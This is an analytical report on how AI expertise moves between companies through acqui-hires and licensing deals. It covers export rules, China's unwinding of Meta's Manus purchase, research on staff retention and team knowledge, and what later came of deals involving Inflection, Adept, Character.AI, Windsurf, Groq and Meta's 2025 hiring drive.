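US export rules can restrict the sharing of know-how even when everyone involved stays in the country. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a firm that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. Showing someone a design or explaining it aloud can count. The rule does not cover permanent residents, people with refugee status or published information.

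To apply the rule to a transfer, an employer first checks whether the technology is on the Commerce Department's control list. It then checks the new employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and whether sending the technology to that country would need a licence. If so, the employer generally needs a licence before giving the person access, unless an exception applies. Suppose a chip designer with a work visa moves from a start-up to a larger firm. The start-up's licence does not automatically cover the larger firm, so the designer may have to wait for access to work they helped create.

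The rules affect language models much less than chips, because the list doesn't cover most general methods for training the models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The list changes often, so whether it covers a disclosure can depend on the date.

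Under a separate restriction, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence since October 2022 to support the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories. The restriction comes closer than merger law to controlling the movement of talent, because it can stop a person from doing a particular job for a particular employer.

### China's reversal of the Manus purchase

Meta bought Manus, whose AI agents browse the web and write reports for users, on 29 December 2025. Most accounts put the price at about $2 billion, though Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* gives $2.5 billion. Because this was a formal acquisition, Meta had a company it could hand back.

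Manus had tried to leave China before its sale to Meta. ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it turned Manus into a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China. China's commerce ministry still said in January 2026 that it would check the purchase against rules on technology exports and overseas investment. Beijing blocked the deal on national security grounds that spring. According to Telecompaper, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, reportedly ordered the reversal.

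Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June, Meta had set up a barrier between its data and Manus's and told staff to phase out Manus. Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. The next day, Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus.

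In August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the purchase, and gave them until 23 August to copy it. It cited regulatory requirements but did not name them. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the company was independent again under its original team by early September. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) said it was rare for such a prominent cross-border technology deal to be reversed.

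The founders regained control of the company and Meta lost its connection to Manus's systems, but ownership took longer to sort out. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) described the future shareholders as unsettled and mentioned talks about the Chinese technology company Tencent taking the largest stake.

Meta owned Manus for more than five months before the June separation, long enough for Meta's engineers to study the software and ask the people who wrote it which approaches had failed. It is unclear whether they did so or whether any Manus employees stayed at Meta. Deleting customers' data doesn't remove any knowledge the engineers gained. The August notice also did not establish whether Meta had kept copies of any code. A state can forbid a firm to use what it learned, but an outsider would struggle to detect a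 violation.

Undoing a reverse acqui-hire would probably be even harder. Manus had a product, customers and founders willing to run it again, whereas Inflection's investors had already received Microsoft's money and its former staff had individual contracts with Microsoft.

### The regimes compared

For Germany, the table gives the rules that the Bundeskartellamt applied in 2024. China's row describes only what happened to Manus.

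| Regime | Trigger | Timing | Power to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK merger review | Control or material influence over a business, or part of one, that passes a size or share test | Notice is usually voluntary; the CMA normally has four months after a deal closes and becomes public | Can order a sale or other remedies after an in-depth inquiry |
| German merger review | Merger above turnover thresholds, or worth over €400 million with substantial German operations | Notice before closing | Can prohibit a merger or order its reversal |
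| EU merger review | Merger above EU turnover thresholds, or a valid referral by a member state | Notice before closing; a referral can come later | Can prohibit a merger or order its reversal |
| DMA, Article 14 | Planned digital-sector merger by a gatekeeper | Notice before closing; public summary later | None |
| UK security screening | Control of a company or asset, including a right to use know-how | Up to five years afterwards, or six months once the government knows | Can block, impose conditions or order a reversal |
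| US export rules | Disclosure of controlled technology to a foreign national | Licence needed before disclosure | Can punish a violation, but not recover the knowledge |
| China, in the Manus case | Foreign purchase of a company with Chinese origins, on security grounds | After closing | Ordered the purchase reversed |

These regimes differ in how much they make public. The CMA publishes its merger decisions with confidential passages removed. The British government publishes a notice when it blocks a deal or attaches conditions under the National Security and Investment Act, but normally says nothing about deals it clears. US export licences are confidential, so outsiders may never learn that a firm needed one to let a new employee see a chip design.

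## Estimating how much know-how moves with people

The British authority concluded that Microsoft had acquired Inflection's know-how by hiring its team, but it did not have to say how much. Nobody can measure know-how directly, so economists have studied what happens to people who lose a close colleague, how long staff stay after another firm buys their company, and how firms perform after hiring from one another. Their results put rough bounds on how much know-how moves in a deal like Nvidia's with Poolside, although hardly any of this research covers frontier AI laboratories.

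### Knowledge in documents, heads and teams

Some of a laboratory's know-how is in its code, training settings and experiment logs. A licence can cover all of these, and copying them takes little time.

Other knowledge stays in one person's head, and a firm can get it by hiring that person. For example, an engineer who has looked after several large training runs may be able to tell from the shape of a graph that a run is about to fail, and may never have written down how because nobody asked.

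Some knowledge is useful only among people who have worked together. They know whose estimates to trust, who understands which part of the code, and which arguments they have already settled. If a rival hires one member of such a team, neither firm has this knowledge any more.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, argue that documents capture less of the know-how for AI than for older business software. Vendors of accounting or customer-record systems supply manuals and training courses, so one firm can copy another's practices fairly easily. AI systems need repeated experiments on a firm's own data, and even their developers often can't explain why something works. The argument is about ordinary companies adopting AI, but it probably applies at least as strongly to training a frontier model, where experiments are expensive and firms seldom publish their failures.

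### What losing a colleague costs

Good teams have more reason to stay together, so comparing stable teams with unstable ones would exaggerate the value of working together. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, avoided this problem by studying inventors' deaths, which end a collaboration whether or not it was going well. In US tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012, they found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications, and compared the two groups' co-inventors.

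Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors were earning about 4% less than the comparison group. Their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower. Colleagues who had never shared a patent with the inventor showed no such effect, so disruption at the employer did not explain it. The effect was largest for pairs who had worked together a lot, and most of it came from the loss of future joint inventions.

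Jaravel and colleagues also found that collaborations became more valuable as people completed more projects together. A team that has trained three models should therefore lose more from a split than one that formed six months ago. The 15% is the average decline after losing one collaborator, so it doesn't measure how much of a firm's know-how its teams hold.

Bankruptcies resemble the AI deals more closely, because whole groups lose their employer at once. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, found that inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their firm failed. But people who had worked together often moved to the same new employer, and those who did became more productive. Employers may have hired the best teams intact, which would account for part of the gain. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a team can carry its shared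 knowledge to a new firm.

Losing a leading scientist can also reduce the output of their collaborators. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. Co-authors working on similar topics lost the most, while those who might have relied on the star for access to funding lost no more than others. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that losing the star's ideas hurt co-authors more than losing their patronage or labour.

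A later study by Azoulay and others, however, found that after a star scientist died, papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8%, according to Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015). An unusual number of these papers became highly cited, and many were by newcomers to the field. A laboratory that loses its chief scientist may likewise give other people's ideas more attention, although a company short of money may not last long enough to benefit.

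When someone joined also matters. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) found that in US start-ups, the death of a non-founder who had joined in the first year reduced revenue and employment for at least ten years, while the death of a later recruit had only a small and temporary effect. Joining dates are therefore worth recording next to job titles in a list of people who moved.

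All these studies measure the damage to those left behind. A receiving firm may not gain everything the sending firm loses. Someone who changes jobs can also still publish, unlike someone who has died.

### How long acquired staff stay

A firm can soon lose the know-how it gains. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) used US Census records to follow the staff of 3,700 high-tech start-ups that other firms bought between 1990 and 2011. It compared 230,000 acquired workers with 1.6 million regular hires that the same buyers made in the same year, matching the two groups on pay, age and gender.

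Kim found that 34% of acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12% of similar ordinary hires. Somers gives 33% in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, using an earlier draft. Kim counted workers as having left only if they did no work for the buyer in the following calendar year, so the share who left within twelve months may have been higher. Ng and Stuart (2022) found a similar pattern in a separate set of more than 30 million résumés in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*.

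Kim's explanation is that ordinary recruits knowingly choose their new employer, while acquired workers mostly learn of the sale when everyone else does. To test this, Kim scored each firm by how many of its former employees had later joined start-ups. A higher score for the start-up than for its buyer suggested that the two were very different places to work. Acquired workers were much more likely to leave when there was such a gap, but the same mismatch made almost no difference to whether ordinary hires left.

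The best-paid quarter of acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year. Kim suspects they were waiting for shares they would forfeit by leaving sooner. The six-month check of public profiles suggested above would miss these departures, so it's worth repeating after one and two years.

The Census records don't separate resignations from dismissals. Kim partly dealt with this by leaving out the roughly 10% of acquired workers who did not stay with the buyer for at least two quarters. Among workers who left, acquired workers were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires, which suggests that mass dismissals were not the main cause of the departures.

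In the published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim reports a smaller gap for people who had been at the start-up longer, for teams whose founders stayed, and for start-ups that the buyer ran as separate units. Buyers with more acquisition experience also kept more people. In *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition*, Kim (2024) explains that many of those who leave start their own companies, some of which compete with the buyer.

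### An estimate for Poolside

If all 109 people with offers joined Nvidia and left at the rate Kim found for acquired workers, 37 would leave in the first year and 72 would remain. The table varies both assumptions.

| Share who join | First-year exit rate | Still at Nvidia after a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 109 | 12%, as for ordinary hires | 96 |
| All 109 | 34%, as for acquired workers | 72 |
| 90%, or 98 people | 12% | 86 |
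| 90%, or 98 people | 34% | 65 |

The 90% stands in for the acceptance rate, which nobody has published. It is based on Kim's figure for people who never properly joined, some of whom may never have received an offer.

One reason to expect an exit rate below 34% is that each Poolside employee could decline Nvidia's offer. Those who join will have chosen to, and Kim thinks this kind of choice keeps ordinary recruits in place. But their choice was constrained, because Poolside had stopped building frontier models and their old work was ending. The founders are also not moving, which removes one of the conditions that helped buyers keep acquired staff.

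Kim's data also end in 2011, cover every kind of high-tech worker, and leave out founders and the earliest employees. AI researchers in 2026 have far better outside offers than most of those workers had, but Nvidia can afford to pay them generously to stay. A range of 65 to 96 is reasonable until the number can be counted from public profiles.

Poolside's chief executive says fewer than 70 people built its Laguna model. If all of them joined and 34% then left, at most about 46 would remain.

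The loss of shared knowledge would be proportionally larger than the loss of staff. A group of 109 people contains 5,886 possible pairs and a group of 72 contains only 2,556, so losing a third of the staff at random would break up 57% of the pairs. The actual loss could be smaller, because most of those pairs never worked closely together and friends often leave together. It could also be much larger if the two people who ran the main training runs went to different firms.

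### What staff flows can predict

Two recent studies follow AI workers between firms on a much larger scale, using job histories that the data company Revelio Labs collects from online profiles. Wang and colleagues used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to map moves among more than 16,000 US companies. They then estimated a production function, which relates a firm's output to its capital and labour, and included as another input the AI investments of the companies that firm had hired from.

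Wang and colleagues found that firms produced more when they hired AI workers from companies that had invested heavily in AI. After adjusting for workforce size, the gain was two to three times as large as the equivalent gain for other information technology. It was large when the workers came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments, but small when their old employers lacked these traits. The researchers think workers at companies with these traits had learned a wider range of tasks. If so, a small laboratory could pass on more know-how per person than a giant one, though the study did not test this for frontier models.

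*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from about 535 million records in 58 countries and analyses moves between 2010 and 2022 among listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. It counts a move if the job the person left matched any of 213 AI-related terms.

Arrivals of AI workers became much more concentrated. Among firms that received any, the top tenth received 55.8% of arrivals in 2010 and 73% in 2022. The leading group changed fairly often, however. In an average year, 72.6% of the most central US firms kept that status, compared with 90.5% in the network of other workers.

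Li and colleagues measured how central a firm was using PageRank, the method Google devised for ranking web pages. A firm scores highly if it attracts a large share of the people leaving other high-scoring firms, so the score depends on where recruits come from as well as how many there are.

A rise of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a 2.3% higher enterprise value the following year, after accounting for the company's assets and the size of its workforce. Enterprise value is roughly the value of a company's shares plus its debts, minus its cash. Firms whose ranking jumped sharply went on to become about 10% more valuable than similar firms without a jump, but the margin of error runs from under 1% to about 21%. Evidence of higher profits was weaker.

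Neither study shows that know-how from the old employers caused these gains. A company with a promising product may attract good researchers and investors at the same time. Investors may also bid up the shares on news of the hires, before the recruits have produced anything. And able recruits can raise output without bringing any of their old employer's methods.

Such numbers can easily mislead. In one regression, companies with more AI employees had slightly lower values the next year, after controlling for the other factors. This is more likely because the number of AI staff overlaps with other measures of size in the same equation than because hiring AI staff destroys value.

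Wang and colleagues went further towards establishing a cause by using differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-compete clauses. These differences affect who can move but have little to do with how promising a particular employer is. The results held up, but the method assumes that enforcement affects output only through hiring, which is hard to verify.

The samples are a bigger problem for readers interested in frontier AI. Li and colleagues left out moves to and from OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-ups in the deals above because these were private companies in those years. Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central US firms in 2022. The findings describe the wider market for AI staff and do not show how much model capability a given number of researchers adds.

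### Hiring people to keep them from a rival

A firm may also hire people it can't use well, so that a competitor doesn't get them. Economists call this talent hoarding. The sending firm loses more capability than the receiving firm gains, so a record that treats the two amounts as equal would be wrong.

Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, model two competing firms and a start-up in an unrelated market. Each firm is either a good or a poor match for the start-up's team, and only that firm knows which. The first firm may bid for the start-up, and if that fails, the second may. The combined profit of the buyer and the start-up rises if the match is good and falls if it is poor. Either way, the buyer's competitor never gains and usually loses.

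Suppose each firm earns 100 and the start-up earns 10. If the first firm bought the start-up but was a poor match for it, the combined business would earn 106, less than the 110 that the two earn separately. Paying the start-up's owner 10 would leave the first firm with 96, less than the 100 it earns now but more than the 80 it would earn if the second firm turned out to be a good match and bought the team.

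The first firm therefore accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a possible loss of 20. Buying is worthwhile if there is more than a 20% chance that its competitor is a good match. The team then produces less inside the firm than it would have on its own, and customers lose the start-up's product.

This happens more readily with people than with technology. A firm that buys software it can't use well can license it to a competitor that can, and both profit. But the firm doesn't own its employees, so it can only try to stop them leaving.

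Hoarding also makes jobs less secure. Benkert and colleagues show that it always increases hiring and can increase layoffs in a downturn. Meta cut more than 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, a few months after its recruitment drive. The cuts are consistent with the prediction, but equally consistent with an ordinary reorganisation, and the people laid off may not have been the new recruits.

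Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2025), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, describe a different motive for acqui-hires. If only two employers want a rare skill, one can buy the other to remove the competition for workers with that skill, and then pay them less. The very large pay offers in AI research make this motive unlikely across the field as a whole, but it could apply in a narrow specialty with few employers.

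Benkert and colleagues accept that their model best fits little-known start-ups, which limits its use for Inflection or Groq. The team's work after it arrives is better evidence of how much know-how moved than the receiving firm's supposed motive. If its members are running experiments, releasing software or appearing together on technical papers, the receiving firm is using them. If most of them have been scattered among unrelated projects after a year, what the sending firm lost is a poor measure of what the receiving firm gained.

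### What limits a transfer

Even people who stay with their new employer and do relevant work can't use everything they know. Trade-secret law bars them from using some of it unless the old employer has given a release, and garden leave in Britain can delay their use of the rest by up to a year.

New arrivals also have to learn unfamiliar systems. An employee of a start-up that a large technology firm bought in 2014 told Kim that the buyer's processes, language and rules "took months to learn". Changing hardware adds to the delay, because a team that moves from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's Trainium has to rewrite or retune much of its fastest code. Poolside's staff trained Laguna on Nvidia chips, so they should lose less time than most.

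Some methods work only at a particular scale. A setting that keeps a small training run stable can ruin a large one, and techniques for coordinating tens of thousands of chips are of little use to a start-up with a few hundred. According to TNW's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026), Nvidia is working towards an open model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights). Poolside's staff never used the large cluster that their company lost, so Nvidia is paying partly for their ability to work out what changes at a larger scale. Their record with Laguna is only suggestive evidence of that ability.

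Methods also go out of date, as the British authority pointed out in Inflection's case. Suppose, for illustration, that after a year half of a team's methods are obsolete and a third of its members have left. If each person knew different methods, about a third of the original methods would be both current and still known to the team (two-thirds times one-half). The ability to find new methods lasts longer, and is probably the better reason to hire a team.

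### Whether AI tools make staff less decisive

If AI agents can write a training pipeline and run the experiments to improve it, a firm may no longer need to hire the people who built another firm's pipeline. Discovery Loop built its own basic tools within days in 2026, which is some evidence for this, but its founders' experience may explain the speed just as well.

The staff-flow studies can't show whether AI tools will give more firms access to expertise or add to the lead of those that already attract the best people, because their data end in 2022 and 2023. Li and colleagues leave this open. They cite workplace evidence that generative AI helps less experienced workers most, which suggests wider access. But that evidence comes from ordinary jobs, where AI can learn from answers experts have already given, whereas it can't learn from the results of a rival's unpublished training runs.

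Poolside's letter to investors, as reported by TNW, distinguishes problems that enough intelligence can solve, such as those in software, from problems that also need real-world experiments, such as curing cancer. Training a frontier model seems to involve both. AI agents can write the code, but someone still has to pay for the large runs that show whether a method works, so people who have already seen the results of such runs stay valuable.

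AI tools probably reduce the value of hiring many programmers sooner than the value of hiring the few people who chose the experiments and saw which ones failed. A deal that moves five such people could eventually matter more than one that moves a hundred engineers, and it would be much easier to miss.

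## Checking what the receiving firm and the remaining company did next

A receiving firm's later products can show whether it used the know-how it obtained. The earliest of these deals are now more than two years old, so there are models and chips to examine, and the start-ups have had time to recover or decline.

### The before-and-after method

1. Date the transfer. Use the day the team started work or, if nobody has published it, the day of the announcement.
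2. Find the first product or model that the transferred people led. Look for their names in the announcement or on a technical paper, since merely working at the firm is not enough.
3. Compare its test results with those of the receiving firm's best earlier model, and with the leading model at both dates.
4. List everything else that could explain an improvement, such as more computing power, other recruits, a separate licence, or methods that the whole field had learned by then.

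The leading model's score is a useful comparison because every firm improves. Suppose a firm scored 30 before a deal, when the leader scored 40, and 50 two years later, when the leader scored 58. The firm gained 20 points but narrowed the gap by only two.

Both measurements have to come from the same version of a test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, replaced several parts of its Intelligence Index in October 2026. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points on the old version to 12 on the new one, probably more because of the new tests than any change in the models.

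It also helps to check two kinds of test. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon second in Arena's ranking for 16–22 November. The same model came sixth in late October on Artificial Analysis's index, which covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Arena measures what people like, and its margins can be tiny. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth, 16 points behind the leader, so voters would prefer the leader to it about 52% of the time.

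The time between a transfer and a product launch is also evidence of how much the incoming team contributed. A large model takes many months to plan, train and refine, so a team that arrives a few weeks before the launch can't have built much of the model.

### Microsoft after Inflection

Microsoft (2024) announced on 19 March 2024 that Mustafa Suleyman would run a new organisation called Microsoft AI, with another Inflection co-founder, Karén Simonyan, as its chief scientist. About six months later, Microsoft relaunched its consumer assistant, Copilot, with voice conversations and a warmer tone similar to that of Inflection's Pi.

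Microsoft took much longer to release a large model of its own. MAI-1-preview came out in August 2025, 17 months after the transfer, and entered Arena's ranking in 13th place. Before the deal, Microsoft's own language models had mostly been the small Phi series, and it depended on OpenAI for larger ones. Ranking 13th was therefore an advance, but it did not put Microsoft at the frontier.

The next step came in June 2026, after 26 months. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) describes a reasoning model that matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test, and that professional raters preferred to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a 1,276-task comparison. But *microsoft strikes out on its own* notes that the model trailed rivals on graduate-level science and agentic coding in Microsoft's own tests.

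In October Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, which had finished pretraining but not the later stages that make a model useful to customers. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the computing power, according to 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026).

A month later Suleyman was more modest in public. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he described the two models as "in the same ballpark" and gave Microsoft's score on OpenAI's own test as 0.819. The test measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. So about 31 months after the transfer, Microsoft had a pretrained model well ahead of GPT-4 but behind OpenAI's latest.

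By July, Microsoft had also started running some features of its apps on its own models instead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's, as Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*. Lower cost may have been the main reason. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) puts MAI Code 2 at 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price. It is harder to establish independently how Microsoft's models compare with its rivals'. None was in the top six on Artificial Analysis's index in late October, when Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google held the sixth.

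How much of this came from Inflection? Several other explanations are at least as good:

- Computing power. Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* says that Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while xAI used more than 100,000 for Grok. Microsoft could afford far more chips than Inflection could, and in a June 2026 speech, which Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) reproduces, the company itself declared that "Intelligence is now a function of compute."
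- OpenAI's methods. Microsoft has had rights to OpenAI's confidential research, and Suleyman told staff that the October comparison drew on private technical information about OpenAI's models. Microsoft says it did not train MAI Thinking 1 on the outputs of other companies' models. That rules out distillation from OpenAI, but not the use of OpenAI's methods.
- The 2025 contract. Microsoft gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone only in October 2025, and its strongest models all came after that.
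- Other recruits. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, names Ali Farhadi as the leader of Microsoft's Superintelligence team in August 2026. Farhadi came from the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, and not from Inflection. Microsoft also hired from Google, though not always for long. Neowin's *Four months after Google exit, Microsoft AI CVP Amar Subramanya defects* reports that Subramanya soon moved on to Apple.

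The claim about a quarter of the computing power is limited evidence against the first explanation, because Microsoft may have achieved some of the reduction simply by training later. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the computing power needed across the field falls to a quarter in 16 months.

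The transfer clearly gave Microsoft a core team for building its own models and a leader, Suleyman, who was still in charge in November 2026. It is much less clear that the models contain anything specific to Inflection.

### Amazon after Adept

Amazon's later product more clearly resembles the startup's work. Adept had worked since 2022 on software that operates a web browser for its user. Amazon hired its founders in June 2024 and put one of them, David Luan, in charge of a new laboratory in San Francisco. In March 2025, the laboratory released a preview of Nova Act, an agent that operates a web browser.

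The resemblance is good evidence that the team continued its old work. Amazon had no comparable browser agent before the deal, so any working version was an improvement. Amazon reported that Nova Act scored 94% on a test of finding text on a web page, against 90% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 88% for OpenAI's agent. That test covers only a small part of an agent's job, and Amazon gave no result for WebVoyager, a widely used test of complete tasks on real websites. It is unclear how Nova Act compares with other agents in independent tests as of late 2026.

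Amazon would probably have built a browser agent without Adept, though perhaps later. It already had the Nova models and several hundred people building them, and all the large AI labs were developing agents in 2024.

Luan announced in February 2026 that he was leaving Amazon, about 20 months after arriving. The timing fits the delayed departures that Kim found among well-paid acquired workers. By then Amazon had put Pieter Abbeel, a founder of the robotics start-up Covariant, in charge of research on its frontier models. Abbeel had also joined through a reverse acqui-hire, which Amazon had presented as a robotics deal. A firm can move transferred people to work that has little to do with the deal's announced purpose.

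### Google after Character.AI and Windsurf

Google's deal with Character.AI looks impressive if one starts from the results. Noam Shazeer returned to Google in August 2024 and became a technical leader of Gemini with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. Google released the first Gemini 2.0 model four months later, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Arena in March 2025. In November 2026, Gemini 4 models held the top three places there.

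An experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro had already reached first place on Arena on 1 August 2024, the day before Character.AI announced the agreement, so Google's later ranking can't show much improvement. Four months is also a short time for a new leader to change a large model, and Gemini 2.0 must have been well under way when Shazeer arrived.

Before leaving Google in 2021, Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and had done early work on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Google already had both ideas before he returned, and used them in Gemini 1.5. It regained his judgement about what to try next, which no benchmark measures separately.

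Dean and Vinyals left Google in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop. Gemini 4 Argon was on Artificial Analysis's index less than three months later, so much of the work on it probably took place before they left. A firm's ranking can stay high for some time after the people responsible for it leave. It is unclear who led the final work on Gemini 4.

The result is clearer for Google's coding tools. Google hired Windsurf's leaders in July 2025 and that November launched Antigravity, a program in which AI agents write and test code. Varun Mohan, formerly Windsurf's chief executive, introduced it to the public. Four months is quick for a new coding program, and early users suspected that Google had built it on Windsurf's software. If so, the licence saved Google time that hiring alone could not have.

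However, Antigravity's performance depends heavily on the model inside it, and Google launched Antigravity on the same day as Gemini 3. Anyone using a test that compares coding models will therefore credit Gemini with most of what Windsurf's team contributed, or credit the team with most of what Gemini contributed. Thirteen months after the transfer, Google was in talks with Mechanize, reportedly to improve its coding models, which is a sign that the transfer did not meet all of Google's needs.

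### Meta after its 2025 hiring

Meta had the largest change on a single public ranking. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick, which came 32nd on Arena. An unreleased version that Meta had tuned for conversation had earlier reached second place. In November 2026 Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth, down from third after a new Gemini model overtook it that week.

Alexandr Wang and Shengjia Zhao led the division that built the Muse models. The first, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, nine months after Zuckerberg announced the division. The timing fits a team that started over, and Meta said it rebuilt its training software during those months.

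Meta was also buying large numbers of chips. It spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend at least $115 billion in 2026. But Meta said its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a year of ordinary progress cuts the computing power needed by about two-thirds. If Meta's figure is right, its methods improved faster than the field's, and its new researchers are the most obvious reason.

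Meta's existing staff might have achieved part of the gain without the recruits. Llama 4 was a disappointment even by Meta's standards, so a return to the company's usual form would have looked like a large improvement.

We also can't tell from the Muse models how much the OpenAI recruits contributed and how much came from Wang and the others from Scale AI. At least two of the OpenAI recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI within weeks. OpenAI still had some of the highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026, which suggests that losing the researchers in Meta's memo did it little lasting damage.

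### Nvidia after Groq

Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX in March 2026, less than three months after its deal with Groq. Designing a new chip and bringing it to production usually takes years, so Groq's engineers must have done most of the work before they moved. The product is therefore better evidence of what Nvidia licensed than of what the team achieved at Nvidia.

Nvidia's product based on Groq's design is the clearest sign of a technical transfer in any of these cases. Groq's chips keep a model's weights in fast memory on the chip itself, whereas Nvidia's main processors fetch them from separate memory chips. Nvidia had sold nothing like this before, and it kept Groq's name on the product, so more computing power or a few talented recruits from elsewhere can't explain it.

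It is unclear how the racks compare with Nvidia's other systems on independent tests. A fair comparison would run the same model on both and measure speed, cost and electricity use. The next generation of the chip will be better evidence of what the transferred staff contributed, because they will have designed it at Nvidia.

### The cases compared

"Months" runs from the transfer to the release or announcement of the product named.

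| Transfer | First major product | Months | Who led the work | Independent standing, late 2026 | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | MAI-1-preview | 17 | Suleyman | No model in the top six on Artificial Analysis | OpenAI's methods; other recruits |
| Amazon–Adept | Nova Act | 9 | Luan, who has since left | Unclear | Amazon's existing model team |
| Google–Character.AI | Gemini 2.0 | 4 | Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals; the last two have left | Gemini 4 first to third on Arena; sixth on Artificial Analysis | Google was already at the top |
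| Google–Windsurf | Antigravity | 4 | Mohan introduced it | Unclear | Gemini 3 |
| Meta's 2025 hiring | Muse Spark | 9 | Wang and Zhao | Muse Wonder fourth on Arena | More chips; recovery from a weak model |
| Nvidia–Groq | Groq 3 LPX | Under 3 | Unclear | Unclear | Groq did most of the design before the deal |

The products in this table are too different for an average delay to be useful. Nine months for a browser agent isn't comparable to nine months for a family of large models. A tracker can still use the figures as a rough guide. If a receiving firm has to set up a new model-building team, six months is too early to call the transfer a failure, but two years without a product is good reason to ask what the team has been doing.

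Six cases is a small sample, and it is not random, because the buyers chose the teams, presumably picking ones that they expected to do well and that suited their plans. The buyers also had unusual amounts of money and computing power, so a smaller firm that hired a similar team could not expect the same results.

No one can observe what would have happened without the deals. For example, Microsoft could have hired Farhadi's team two years earlier, and Meta could have promoted its own researchers. The nearest substitute is to compare the receiving firms with firms that had similar resources but made no such deal. There are hardly any, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have all made at least one.

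The cases show that a receiving firm used the people or technology it acquired, and roughly how soon. Where the product closely resembles the start-up's earlier work, as at Amazon and Nvidia, specific know-how probably moved too. The cases can't support a statement such as "the deal raised the firm's capability by 10%".

### What became of the remaining companies

Four labels cover the possible outcomes. A company is "still building models" if it has trained a new model from scratch since the deal. It has "changed its business" if it continues to operate but has stopped its former main technical work. It is "sold" if another firm owns it, and "inactive" if it has few staff and no new products.

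| Remaining company | Status | What it does now |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Changed in business | Sells AI services to companies |
| Adept | Inactive | Four staff by August 2025 |
| Character.AI | Changed in business | Runs its chatbot app on adapted models from other developers |
| Windsurf | Sold | Part of Cognition |
| Groq | Changed in business | Operates data centres that run AI models for customers |

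None of the five earned the first label, although Groq never built large models. Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, said in late 2024 that the company was no longer trying to build next-generation models. Character.AI still makes important decisions about its product. In November 2025, for example, it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. But a company that only adapts other developers' models shouldn't count as a model builder, because adapting a model takes far less money and expertise than training one.

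Windsurf changed owners the fastest, with Cognition agreeing to buy it three days after Google hired its leaders. Within weeks, Cognition had laid off about 30 people and offered the other 200 or so money to leave. But it continued Windsurf's line of coding models, releasing SWE-1.5 in October 2025. A record that ended with Google hiring the founders would omit that Cognition received the customers, the brand and much of the software.

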